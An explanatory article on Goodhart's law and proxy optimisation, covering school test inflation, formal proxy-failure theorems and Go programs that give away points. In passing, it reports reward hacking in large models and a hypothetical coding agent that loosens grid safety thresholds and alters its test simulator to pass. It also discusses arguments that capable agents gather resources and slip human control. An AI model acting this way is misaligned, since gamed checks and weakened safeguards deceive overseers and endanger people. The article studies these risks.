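# How AI systems that optimise a single objective diverge from human purposes

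## Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers usually build or train an AI system to increase one measurable quantity, such as games won, points scored or tests passed. They choose it as a proxy for something they want but cannot easily measure. A system can greatly increase the quantity without achieving what the designers wanted, and sometimes undermines it. Economists and social scientists described this problem in human institutions well before people worried about it in AI, and it has been measured well in schools.

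In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores counted in the evaluation, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test with no consequences for pupils or staff. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the pupils' ethnic group (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). On the national test they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, and most of that rise matched a nationwide improvement.

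Two tests never cover quite the same skills, so a gap between them does not prove that one is wrong. But state scores have repeatedly risen more than national ones. Education Week (2008) reported the testing researcher Daniel Koretz's finding that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on the national one. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests. Some of the gains were real. In mathematics, Texan fourth graders improved clearly more on the national test than the country did, though much less than their state scores suggested.

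The purpose of schooling is what people want from it, which includes several things and is never fully written down. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists future academic work, satisfaction with life, fitness for a job, curiosity and informed citizenship, and notes that these often conflict. A test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a purpose that is hard to measure. Once a state tells its schools to raise the score, the score is also their objective, the quantity they work to increase. The pass mark is a winning criterion, a rule that settles what counts as success. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for outcomes that score higher. A test that decides graduation and pay creates a great deal of this pressure, while one that nobody acts on creates almost none.

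### How a program gets its objective

Programmers can give a program an objective by having it search for the option with the best score. A simple chess program lists the legal moves, works through the possible replies, scores each position it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score. Anything the programmers left out of the score, such as whether the game is interesting, doesn't affect the choice.

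The other way is training. The program starts with a large set of adjustable values, called parameters, and produces some behaviour, such as a move, an answer or a piece of code. A scoring procedure gives that behaviour a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely, and repeats this process many times. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, whatever the reason for the score, so the program need not represent the reward, let alone the purpose behind it.

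For today's large models the reward is nearly always a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this with two functions of a prompt *x* and the model's output *y*. Developers want a true reward, *r\**(*x*, *y*), which nobody can observe. They train the model on a substitute, *r̃*(*x*, *y*), built from human ratings, labels from other AI models or automatic checks. Training on the substitute does no harm as long as the two functions rank outputs in the same order.

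### From monetary targets to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation through the money supply. Each bank set a target for the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart describes this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online reprint of his encyclopedia entry. He writes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have explained some deterioration, but that the worst breakdowns came in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that any pattern found in statistics is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

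Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had no deeper analysis behind it. He later explained that people who face a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target have a reason to ignore the changed behaviour when they notice it, because they would like to report success.

By Manheim's account, the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea before Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's law beside Goodhart's. Campbell's law states that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more its use distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors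 taught the answers to questions that would be on it. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but poor ones when they taught to the test.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was refining a phrase Keith Hoskin had used the year before. In her example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another, even if nobody cheats.

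### Four mechanisms

Strathern's sentence leaves out the causes, of which there are several. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator, meaning anyone who manages by numbers, who wants a goal *G* but can see only a measure *M*. The regulator keeps the states of the world in which *M* reaches some threshold and discards the rest. A higher threshold means more selection pressure. They distinguish four ways in which *M* and *G* diverge. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of their work, illustrates all four with the example of choosing basketball players by height.

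The regressional mechanism comes from statistical noise. If the measure equals the goal plus some error, selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably be a worse player than the best in the game, who was six foot three when this example was first given.

Suppose that a pupil's test score is skill plus luck. Skill averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, luck averages zero with the same spread, and both are normally distributed. Luck then makes up, on average, half of whatever a pupil scores above 50. The top scorer among ten pupils gets about 72, of which 61 points are skill and 11 are luck. The top scorer among a thousand gets about 96, of which 73 points are skill and 23 are luck. The larger group yields a more skilful pupil, but the overestimate of that pupil's skill is about twice as large. Although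 the test is not biased towards any pupil, the top score is likely to overstate the winner's skill. Picking the top scorer is still the right decision if luck is the only problem, as Garrabrant observed in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the essay from which the paper grew.

Extremal failures occur when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone had checked it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at eight foot eleven, needed leg braces to walk. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes something similar in language models under heavy training. Early on, high reward accompanies real quality. Later, the model produces kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

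In the causal mechanism, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. For example, someone who noticed that basketball players are tall might mistakenly take up basketball to grow taller. In Manheim's more realistic example, a teacher sees that pupils who ask questions learn more, so the teacher offers marks for the number of questions asked. Pupils then ask many questions, including some that hold the class back. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could arise in AI. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so an automatic judge may learn to reward length. Training a model against that judge would then produce longer answers that are no better.

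The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with a different aim, who manipulates the measure because the regulator relies on it. For example, aspiring basketball players lie about their height when teams select for it. Manheim and Garrabrant also retell the possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives a rough order in which these mechanisms appear as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If that is right, a proxy can pass every test when optimisation is weak and fail with little warning when it gets stronger.

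*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional type is not Goodhart's law. There is a good case for this, because choosing tall players does not change the relation between height and skill, whereas the relation Goodhart's central bankers relied on broke down. Noise still matters for AI, because a program can examine far more candidates than a talent scout can.

### When harder search makes things worse

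In the example of the pupils, more search always helped, but by less than the scores implied. Proxy failure is the worse case, in which pushing the proxy higher reduces what people value. Which happens depends a good deal on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the law holds only in a very weak form. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal (technically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the law holds in a strong form, and among the top scores a higher measure goes with a lower goal.

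Choosing the action with the highest estimated value can go wrong even without thick-tailed errors, if some estimates are much less accurate than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital article on a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but the highest will belong to a losing action roughly nine times out of ten, because only the estimates for those actions vary enough to be far too high.

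Decision analysts use the term "optimizer's curse" for the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's Curse" combines this with Goodhart's law. Let *V* be what people value and *U* the proxy that a powerful system optimises. The system will tend to end up where *U* exceeds *V*, even without ill will, because very high values of *U* are easiest to find there. This applies to training by small adjustments as well as to searching through a list of options. The obvious remedy is to have the system treat *U* as an uncertain estimate of *V*. Yudkowsky replies that someone must then define "estimate of *V*", and the search will find any mistake in that definition too.

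According to the article, nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse, and when errors are normally distributed, choosing the highest proxy remains the best policy. Garrabrant's essay gives a simple example in which it does not. A proxy and a goal are correlated, each has an average of zero, and only combinations inside a large circle around that average are possible. If we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy, drawing more points at first improves both quantities. With enough draws, however, the search reaches the edge of the circle, and the point there with the highest proxy has a goal value of about zero. Although the two quantities are correlated, the limit on which combinations are possible determines the result at the edge.

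This suggests stopping early, and some theory supports that. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats optimisation pressure as an explicit parameter. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless people have specified the proxy in an astronomical amount of detail. But however little detail they can specify, some proxy will improve on the present state of affairs if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. Designers must still find that proxy and know when to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that not every proxy turns harmful, and that people need to check each one under the pressure it will face.

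### How the purpose loses out

Sometimes a system follows the rules but ignores other things that people want. Texan teachers who spent lessons on test preparation broke no rule, but the school day has a fixed length, and Klein and colleagues point out that time spent on the test often meant less time for other subjects. This can happen even if the test is a perfectly accurate measure of reading. A theorem about neglected features gives conditions under which such neglect eventually leaves people worse off overall.

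At other times a system exploits a gap between the score and the task. The contractors in Texarkana did this, and their pupils' scores no longer measured even the narrow material the test covered. AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, or reward hacking if the system learned from a reward signal. A designer who spots the gap can often close it. Neglect is harder to fix because nobody has a full list of what the objective leaves out.

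People may also change how they carry out an activity because of what a system does well. Strathern argued that audit brought new expectations to British universities and put at risk the academic life it examined. People in an audited institution may come to care about the measure instead of the richer things they used to value, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A very capable program can change an activity without setting anyone a target. People copy it because it is good, or leave part of the work to it, possibly a part they had reason to keep. Repairing the program's objective would not help, because the program may already be meeting it perfectly well.

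## A model with two values and one measure

A school that spends more time on the test has less time for everything else. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this kind of neglect mathematically to work out when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. For a school, the features might be reading, mathematics and curiosity. A function called true utility gives the value of each state, and it rises whenever any feature rises. Each feature has a lower bound. Resources are limited, so a cost function rules out states that would require too many. Every feature uses resources, so once they are all in use, raising one feature means lowering another.

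People cannot write down their whole utility function, so they give the AI system, which the paper calls a robot, a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the features. The robot changes the world gradually, by any route that stays within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already written in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a serious problem if people care about one of those variables. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a precise version of this claim, showing that if the process settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy leaves out is then at its lower bound.

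Suppose the robot has stopped while curiosity, which its proxy leaves out, is still above the minimum. Lowering curiosity slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, and the robot could raise the proxy by spending them on reading. So the robot has not yet reached the highest proxy value, and the same reasoning applies until curiosity reaches its minimum.

This argument holds only if all the features compete for the same budget. They often do compete for time and money, but some unmeasured features help to produce the measured one. Pupils who sleep well probably get better marks, so a school that cared only about marks would still have a reason to protect their sleep. The model excludes such cases because it assumes that cutting any feature saves resources.

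Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two features the designers choose to measure.

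### Happiness and beauty on one budget

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a model simple enough to work out by hand. People care about happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and true utility is *x* + *y*. Neither *x* nor *y* can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so a moderate amount of both requires less than a large amount of one. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of about 6.64.

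Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the robot's proxy is *x* alone. The robot ends at about (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25. The table gives the most happiness the budget allows at each level of beauty.

| Beauty (*y*) | Most happiness possible (*x*) | True utility (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

If the world starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, the robot can first put the unused part of the budget into happiness, which raises true utility to 6.58. After that, each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the one before. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness. By the end, true utility is 1.75 lower than at the start.

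If the world starts at (2, 2), worth 4, the robot ends in the same place and people gain 0.25. Beauty falls to zero in both cases, as the theorem predicts. The theorem does not determine whether people lose overall, which depends on how good the world was at the start and how much they can gain in exchange for the neglected feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may even be the best one. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. The robot ends at (0, 5), worth 10, and no state within the budget is better, because *y* was always the better use of resources.

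The theorem also covers proxies that have no value in themselves. Suppose people care only about *x*, and the robot maximises *y* because the two have usually risen together. *x* is then the neglected feature, and it falls to its minimum. Neth suggests that this is one reason correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

### When people end up worse off

To show that optimisation does real harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the cost function allows, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Loosely, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either bad or ruled out by the cost function. This tends to hold when each additional unit of a feature adds less utility, or more cost, than the one before.

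With this condition they prove a much stronger result. For any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below it if some neglected feature can fall far enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, the robot would end with a true utility of about −5.7. The condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

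Neth objects that Compactness is too weak. His example satisfies it, but the robot that starts at (2, 2) leaves people slightly better off, because beauty cannot fall below zero and this limits the harm. The theorem applies only if the lower bounds are low enough, and in the actual world they may not be.

Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If utility can never fall below some level, every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the lower bounds are ignored. To show that this has little to do with proxy failure, he replaces *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x*+*y*)), which ranks all the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The best state is the same and the robot still ends in the corner, but Compactness now fails, so the theorem no longer applies.

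Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one neglected feature is above its minimum. The robot drives all the neglected features to their minimum, so it cannot end in such a state. The requirement is modest, and the example meets it because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. However, the robot can still raise true utility without reaching the highest level, as it does when it starts at (2, 2).

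The other condition, Actual Balance, requires that some neglected feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. If it holds, optimising the proxy must eventually make people worse off than they are now. In the example, the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Unlike Compactness, it depends only on how states rank, so it holds in the same cases for *x* + *y* and for Neth's bounded version.

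Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because once a feature is certain to end at its minimum, the claim that all such states are worse than the present leaves little to prove. It is still useful because it replaces a question about the shape of a utility function with one that people can try to answer. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department could perhaps accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but he argues that if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it. He thinks the world is at least somewhat well-rounded in this way, and that there is usually some reason for how things are.

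That seems right for many things people value, though a real system may never have enough control to push a feature to its minimum. Neth accepts that outside events could prevent this, but he thinks relying on them is unwise. His results also describe only the long run and don't show how soon the losses begin. In the example, a robot that started at (3, 3) and stopped when the spare budget ran out would have done people some good.

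Neth also calculates that maximising happiness instead of true utility loses 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4 units of true utility. Finding out what people really value and maximising that is worthwhile if the effort reduces utility by less than this, but often nobody can do it. In decision theory, people should maximise a utility function, but one broad enough to capture what they value is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to write down is open to proxy failure. Neth thinks people can sometimes escape this dilemma by changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse, if they can tell that things are getting worse.

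### Proxies that cannot be hacked

These theorems concern the end point of optimisation. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for a proxy that would be safe at every step. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy, from *π* to *π′*, raises the expected proxy reward *J*₁ but lowers the expected true reward *J*₂, so that *J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π′*) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π′*). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

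Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. It is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

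Ignoring differences in value can be just as risky. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, which are really worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxies in this example stop being safe if the robot can act at random. For example, under the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

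Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant. The proof is simplest for a robot that can pick one of two policies at random and stick with it. If the proxy is unhackable and neither function is constant, some policy is best under both functions and another is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives every level of reward in between. Any other policy then equals one mixture in true reward and one in proxy reward. If these two mixtures differed, one halfway between them would score higher than the policy under one function and lower under the other, making the proxy hackable. So the mixtures must be the same, and the two functions rank all policies alike.

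The result still holds among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, but not when the number of policies is finite, for instance if the robot cannot act at random. In that case, there is always some unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

The definition is very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful policy change exists, even if no training process would ever make it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank a policy that did so too low.

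Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive. They want a definition that covers only reasonable proxies and sets a threshold for how bad the result must be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises their alternative. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is close to Neth's comparison with the present state. If the starting point is the reference, the happiness proxy fails the test from (3, 3) and passes it from (2, 2).

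### Two general arguments

Two recent papers go further and argue that optimising almost any objective people could write is dangerous if the optimisation is strong enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

Maier and colleagues begin by observing that training never fully achieves its objective. A model of finite size cannot represent every function, its training data are only a sample of the inputs it will receive, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters. The model's total shortfall is the sum of these three errors, and few researchers would claim that it is zero in practice. They add that no formal objective captures everything developers want, which is also hard to dispute.

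The argument that a gap between measure and goal leads to disaster relies on theorems like the one described earlier, in which the harm depends largely on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, optimising hard for even an excellent measure is unsafe. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* estimates that when measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99, narrowing the choice beyond the top 14% of options can do harm. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

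Nobody can check how common large errors are, because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues judge that the harmful case is "a plausible default", which is the weakest step in their argument. Not knowing how the errors are distributed is no evidence that large ones are common. They also argue that errors can grow along the many dimensions the objective leaves out. But the sum of many independent errors of limited size is close to normally distributed, which is the nearly harmless case.

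Feedback between a system and its users is a better reason to expect large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* includes a simulated recommender whose designers underestimate how much it will change its users' preferences. Measured and true performance had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The highest true score was 56,539, but the algorithm with the highest measured score had a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who wrote the paper, do not present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

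Most of their theorems also assume that the error is independent of the goal, which they think is probably false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and show that the outcome depends heavily on how the two are related. In one of their cases, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the goal then falls faster when very large errors are rarer. So evidence that large errors are rare would not prove a proxy safe.

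Maier and colleagues then argue that harmful optimisation would lead to a loss of human control. This also requires assuming that capable agents tend to protect themselves and gather resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. But their case for a limit does not depend entirely on these steps. If the harm might be irreversible and nobody can tell in advance where it begins, there is good reason to stop early even if harm is not the default.

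*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* presents a theorem about objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The paper defines a result as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the results of two agents. The first agent knows nothing about the world or what people want. An example is a robot with an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. The second agent is highly capable and maximises an arbitrary objective, which might lead it to rearrange the world into something people would find worthless.

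By the theorem, a safe proxy must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about people's preferences. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single most achievable outcome. An outcome is a complete history of what happens, so *p* is tiny. The proxy must therefore identify a huge number of safe outcomes, in case most of them are impossible. The paper suggests that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

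The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the value of each outcome is an independent random draw, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. No short rule could describe such preferences. But people's real preferences have a great deal of structure. For example, someone who wants to avoid a blackout on Monday also wants to avoid one on Tuesday.

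The paper acknowledges this and proves a second version, in which outcomes form groups of equal value and only the groups are independent. Here *p* is the chance of bringing about some outcome in a group. The paper's argument that *p* stays tiny assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all impossible, which is unlikely for broad groups. An agent that runs an electricity grid could almost never produce one exact history of the grid, but it could usually produce some history in which the lights stay on. If broad groups capture most of what people care about, *p* is large and the theorem requires much less information.

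The practical worry remains, because a short rule can still leave out something important. In the paper's example, a power company's coding agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could correct this objective once they noticed the problem, but according to the paper, there are too many possible failures to exclude them all in advance.

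The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that the agent maximises it with full knowledge of its environment. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model need not maximise anything, and the paper does not establish whether the result applies to it.

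## Go programs that maximise the chance of winning

Go is a good test of these ideas because its rules define success exactly. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to enclose territory. Under the rules most programs use, each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White gets extra points called komi, typically 7.5. The player with more points wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

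### From wins and losses to a winning probability

In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. A neural network called the policy network first learned to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from human games. It then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the game ended. Silver and colleagues call winning "the correct goal", rather than predicting human moves accurately.

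A second network, the value network, learned to predict the result from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. The result is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, regardless of the margin, so the best prediction is the average result of games that continue from that position. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a 90% chance of winning.

To choose a move, AlphaGo simulates many continuations. At each step, it picks the move whose average value so far plus a bonus is highest. The bonus is larger for moves the policy network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search revisits them. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, and uses the average to update the value of every move along the path. Finally, it plays the move it has visited most often.

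### Why a leading program gives points away

An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, gives a simple model of how the chance of winning depends on the lead *L*:

*p*(*L*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βL*))

The curve's slope, *β*, measures how much each point matters. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) built a Go program around this curve. In earlier work on a smaller board, they put the lowest meaningful slope at about 0.01, for the opening on a full-sized board, and the highest at about 10, for the very end of a game, when a single point can decide it.

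Suppose the slope is 1 and the program leads by 10 points. A move that keeps the whole lead gives a winning chance of 0.99995, and a move that wastes two points gives 0.99966. Errors in the value network and the limited number of simulations can easily hide this difference of 0.0003. If the program led by only one point, the same waste would cut its chance from 0.73 to 0.27, a loss about 1,600 times as large.

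Morandin and colleagues compare this to the "vanishing gradient" problem in training neural networks, in which the signal becomes too weak to learn from. When all the values are nearly equal, noise and the bonus mostly determine which move the search chooses. Many moves waste points, so the lead tends to shrink until losing more would endanger the win. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the robot cuts an unmeasured feature to free resources for the measured one. A Go program often gains nothing by wasting two points, but its objective gives it almost no reason to keep them.

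Giving up points sometimes improves the chance of winning. Suppose a program leads by 10 points. One move keeps the full lead but allows a fight, with a 3% chance that the program loses a large group of stones and finishes 20 points behind. Another move avoids the fight but gives up 4 points. With a slope of 1, the safe move wins about 99.8% of the time and the fighting move about 97.0%. The fighting move has the better average margin, 9.1 points against 6, but it loses about twelve times as often. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) points out that human experts make similar choices in many strategy games, simplifying the position when they are ahead and complicating it when they are behind.

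### What commentators saw

Irpan (2016) reported on his blog that commentators were puzzled when AlphaGo played seemingly bad moves that gave up points in its March 2016 match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point. It had led by 10 to 15 points early in the game, according to the Engadget report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained afterwards that the program maximises its chance of winning, not its margin.

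Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, reviewed many of the games that AlphaGo played against itself. He often found that a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrank to half a point over roughly the last twenty moves. When he announced his commentary on one wild game in American Go E-Journal's *Redmond Reviews* (2020), he said it ended with "a half point difference of course". Redmond discussed a loss of points that is harder to explain in the American Go E-Journal (2017). White was ahead and a peaceful endgame seemed likely, but within eight moves White had given away about 20 points in an unexpected trade. A trade can make a player's position safer elsewhere on the board, so the lost points alone are not evidence that White played carelessly.

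Wasted points are harmless only if the program is right about being ahead. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), Redmond described a game in which Master seemed to be "sort of closing up shop", as it had when it was winning against top human players. He wondered whether it had misread a sequence of 60 moves. If the sigmoid's true slope is 0.3 and not 1, an overconfident program that lets a 10-point lead shrink to 8 points lowers its chance of winning from 95% to 92%.

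Gaining or losing a few points barely changes the chance of winning for a program that is far behind, just as for one that is far ahead. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's play collapsed when its chances fell in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, which Lee won. AlphaGo made threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost points or reduced its future options. A human player in that position would usually try to keep the game close and wait for a mistake.

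### Moves that human convention rejected

AlphaGo also played moves that looked bad and turned out to be good. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), DeepMind's own account of the program's style, describes a game in which it placed six stones along the second line from the edge. Go players have a saying that the second line brings only defeat. The stones secured only 4 points of territory and strengthened White's position facing the rest of the board. But they also kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo later wore down White's position and gained a winning advantage.

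In the opening, players had long considered it a mistake to invade a corner early at the point three lines from each edge, because the standard sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded early but left out some of the standard exchanges, so it took the corner territory while conceding less influence. In a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword, it often gave up access to the board outside the corner in return for territory. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, tried this line in a tournament and won. The programs soon influenced professional play much more.

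These moves have a different cause from the slack ones. Sayings about the second line are rules of thumb that people developed as proxies for winning, because nobody could calculate the chance of winning directly. AlphaGo began with human habits, but Chris Maddison, one of its developers, told the University of Toronto that its search could override them when it found moves with better outcomes. By optimising the chance of winning more directly, AlphaGo showed the limits of the human rules.

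### SAI

Morandin and colleagues wanted a program that could aim for a high score without losing the robustness of training on wins. SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, has a network that estimates two numbers for each position: the expected lead on the board, *α*, and the slope, *β*. From these it calculates the chance of winning with any number of bonus points *x*, including komi:

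*τ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(*α* + *x*)))

SAI still learns only from wins and losses, and a single result cannot determine both how large a lead was and how secure it was. The researchers therefore started some training games from lopsided positions and adjusted the komi to make those games even.

With this curve, SAI can choose moves as if its lead were smaller than it is. It averages its winning chance over a range of imaginary penalties, from *a* to *b* points:

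value = (1/(*b* − *a*)) ∫ₐᵇ *p*(*L* − *u*) d*u*

The setting *λ* determines the largest penalty, *b*. When *λ* is 0 there is no penalty, and when it is 1 the largest penalty is big enough to make the current position even. A second setting, *μ*, determines the smallest penalty, *a*, in the same way. In the example of the 10-point lead, with *λ* = 1 and *μ* = 0, the move that keeps the lead has a value of 0.93 and the move that wastes two points has 0.79, so the search can now easily distinguish them.

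Morandin and colleagues tested these settings on a 9 by 9 board, using three strong networks. The table gives the networks' average results as White when the penalties applied only while SAI was ahead. The margins cover only the games SAI won.

| *λ*, *μ* | Wins against an equal network | Margin | Wins against a weaker network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
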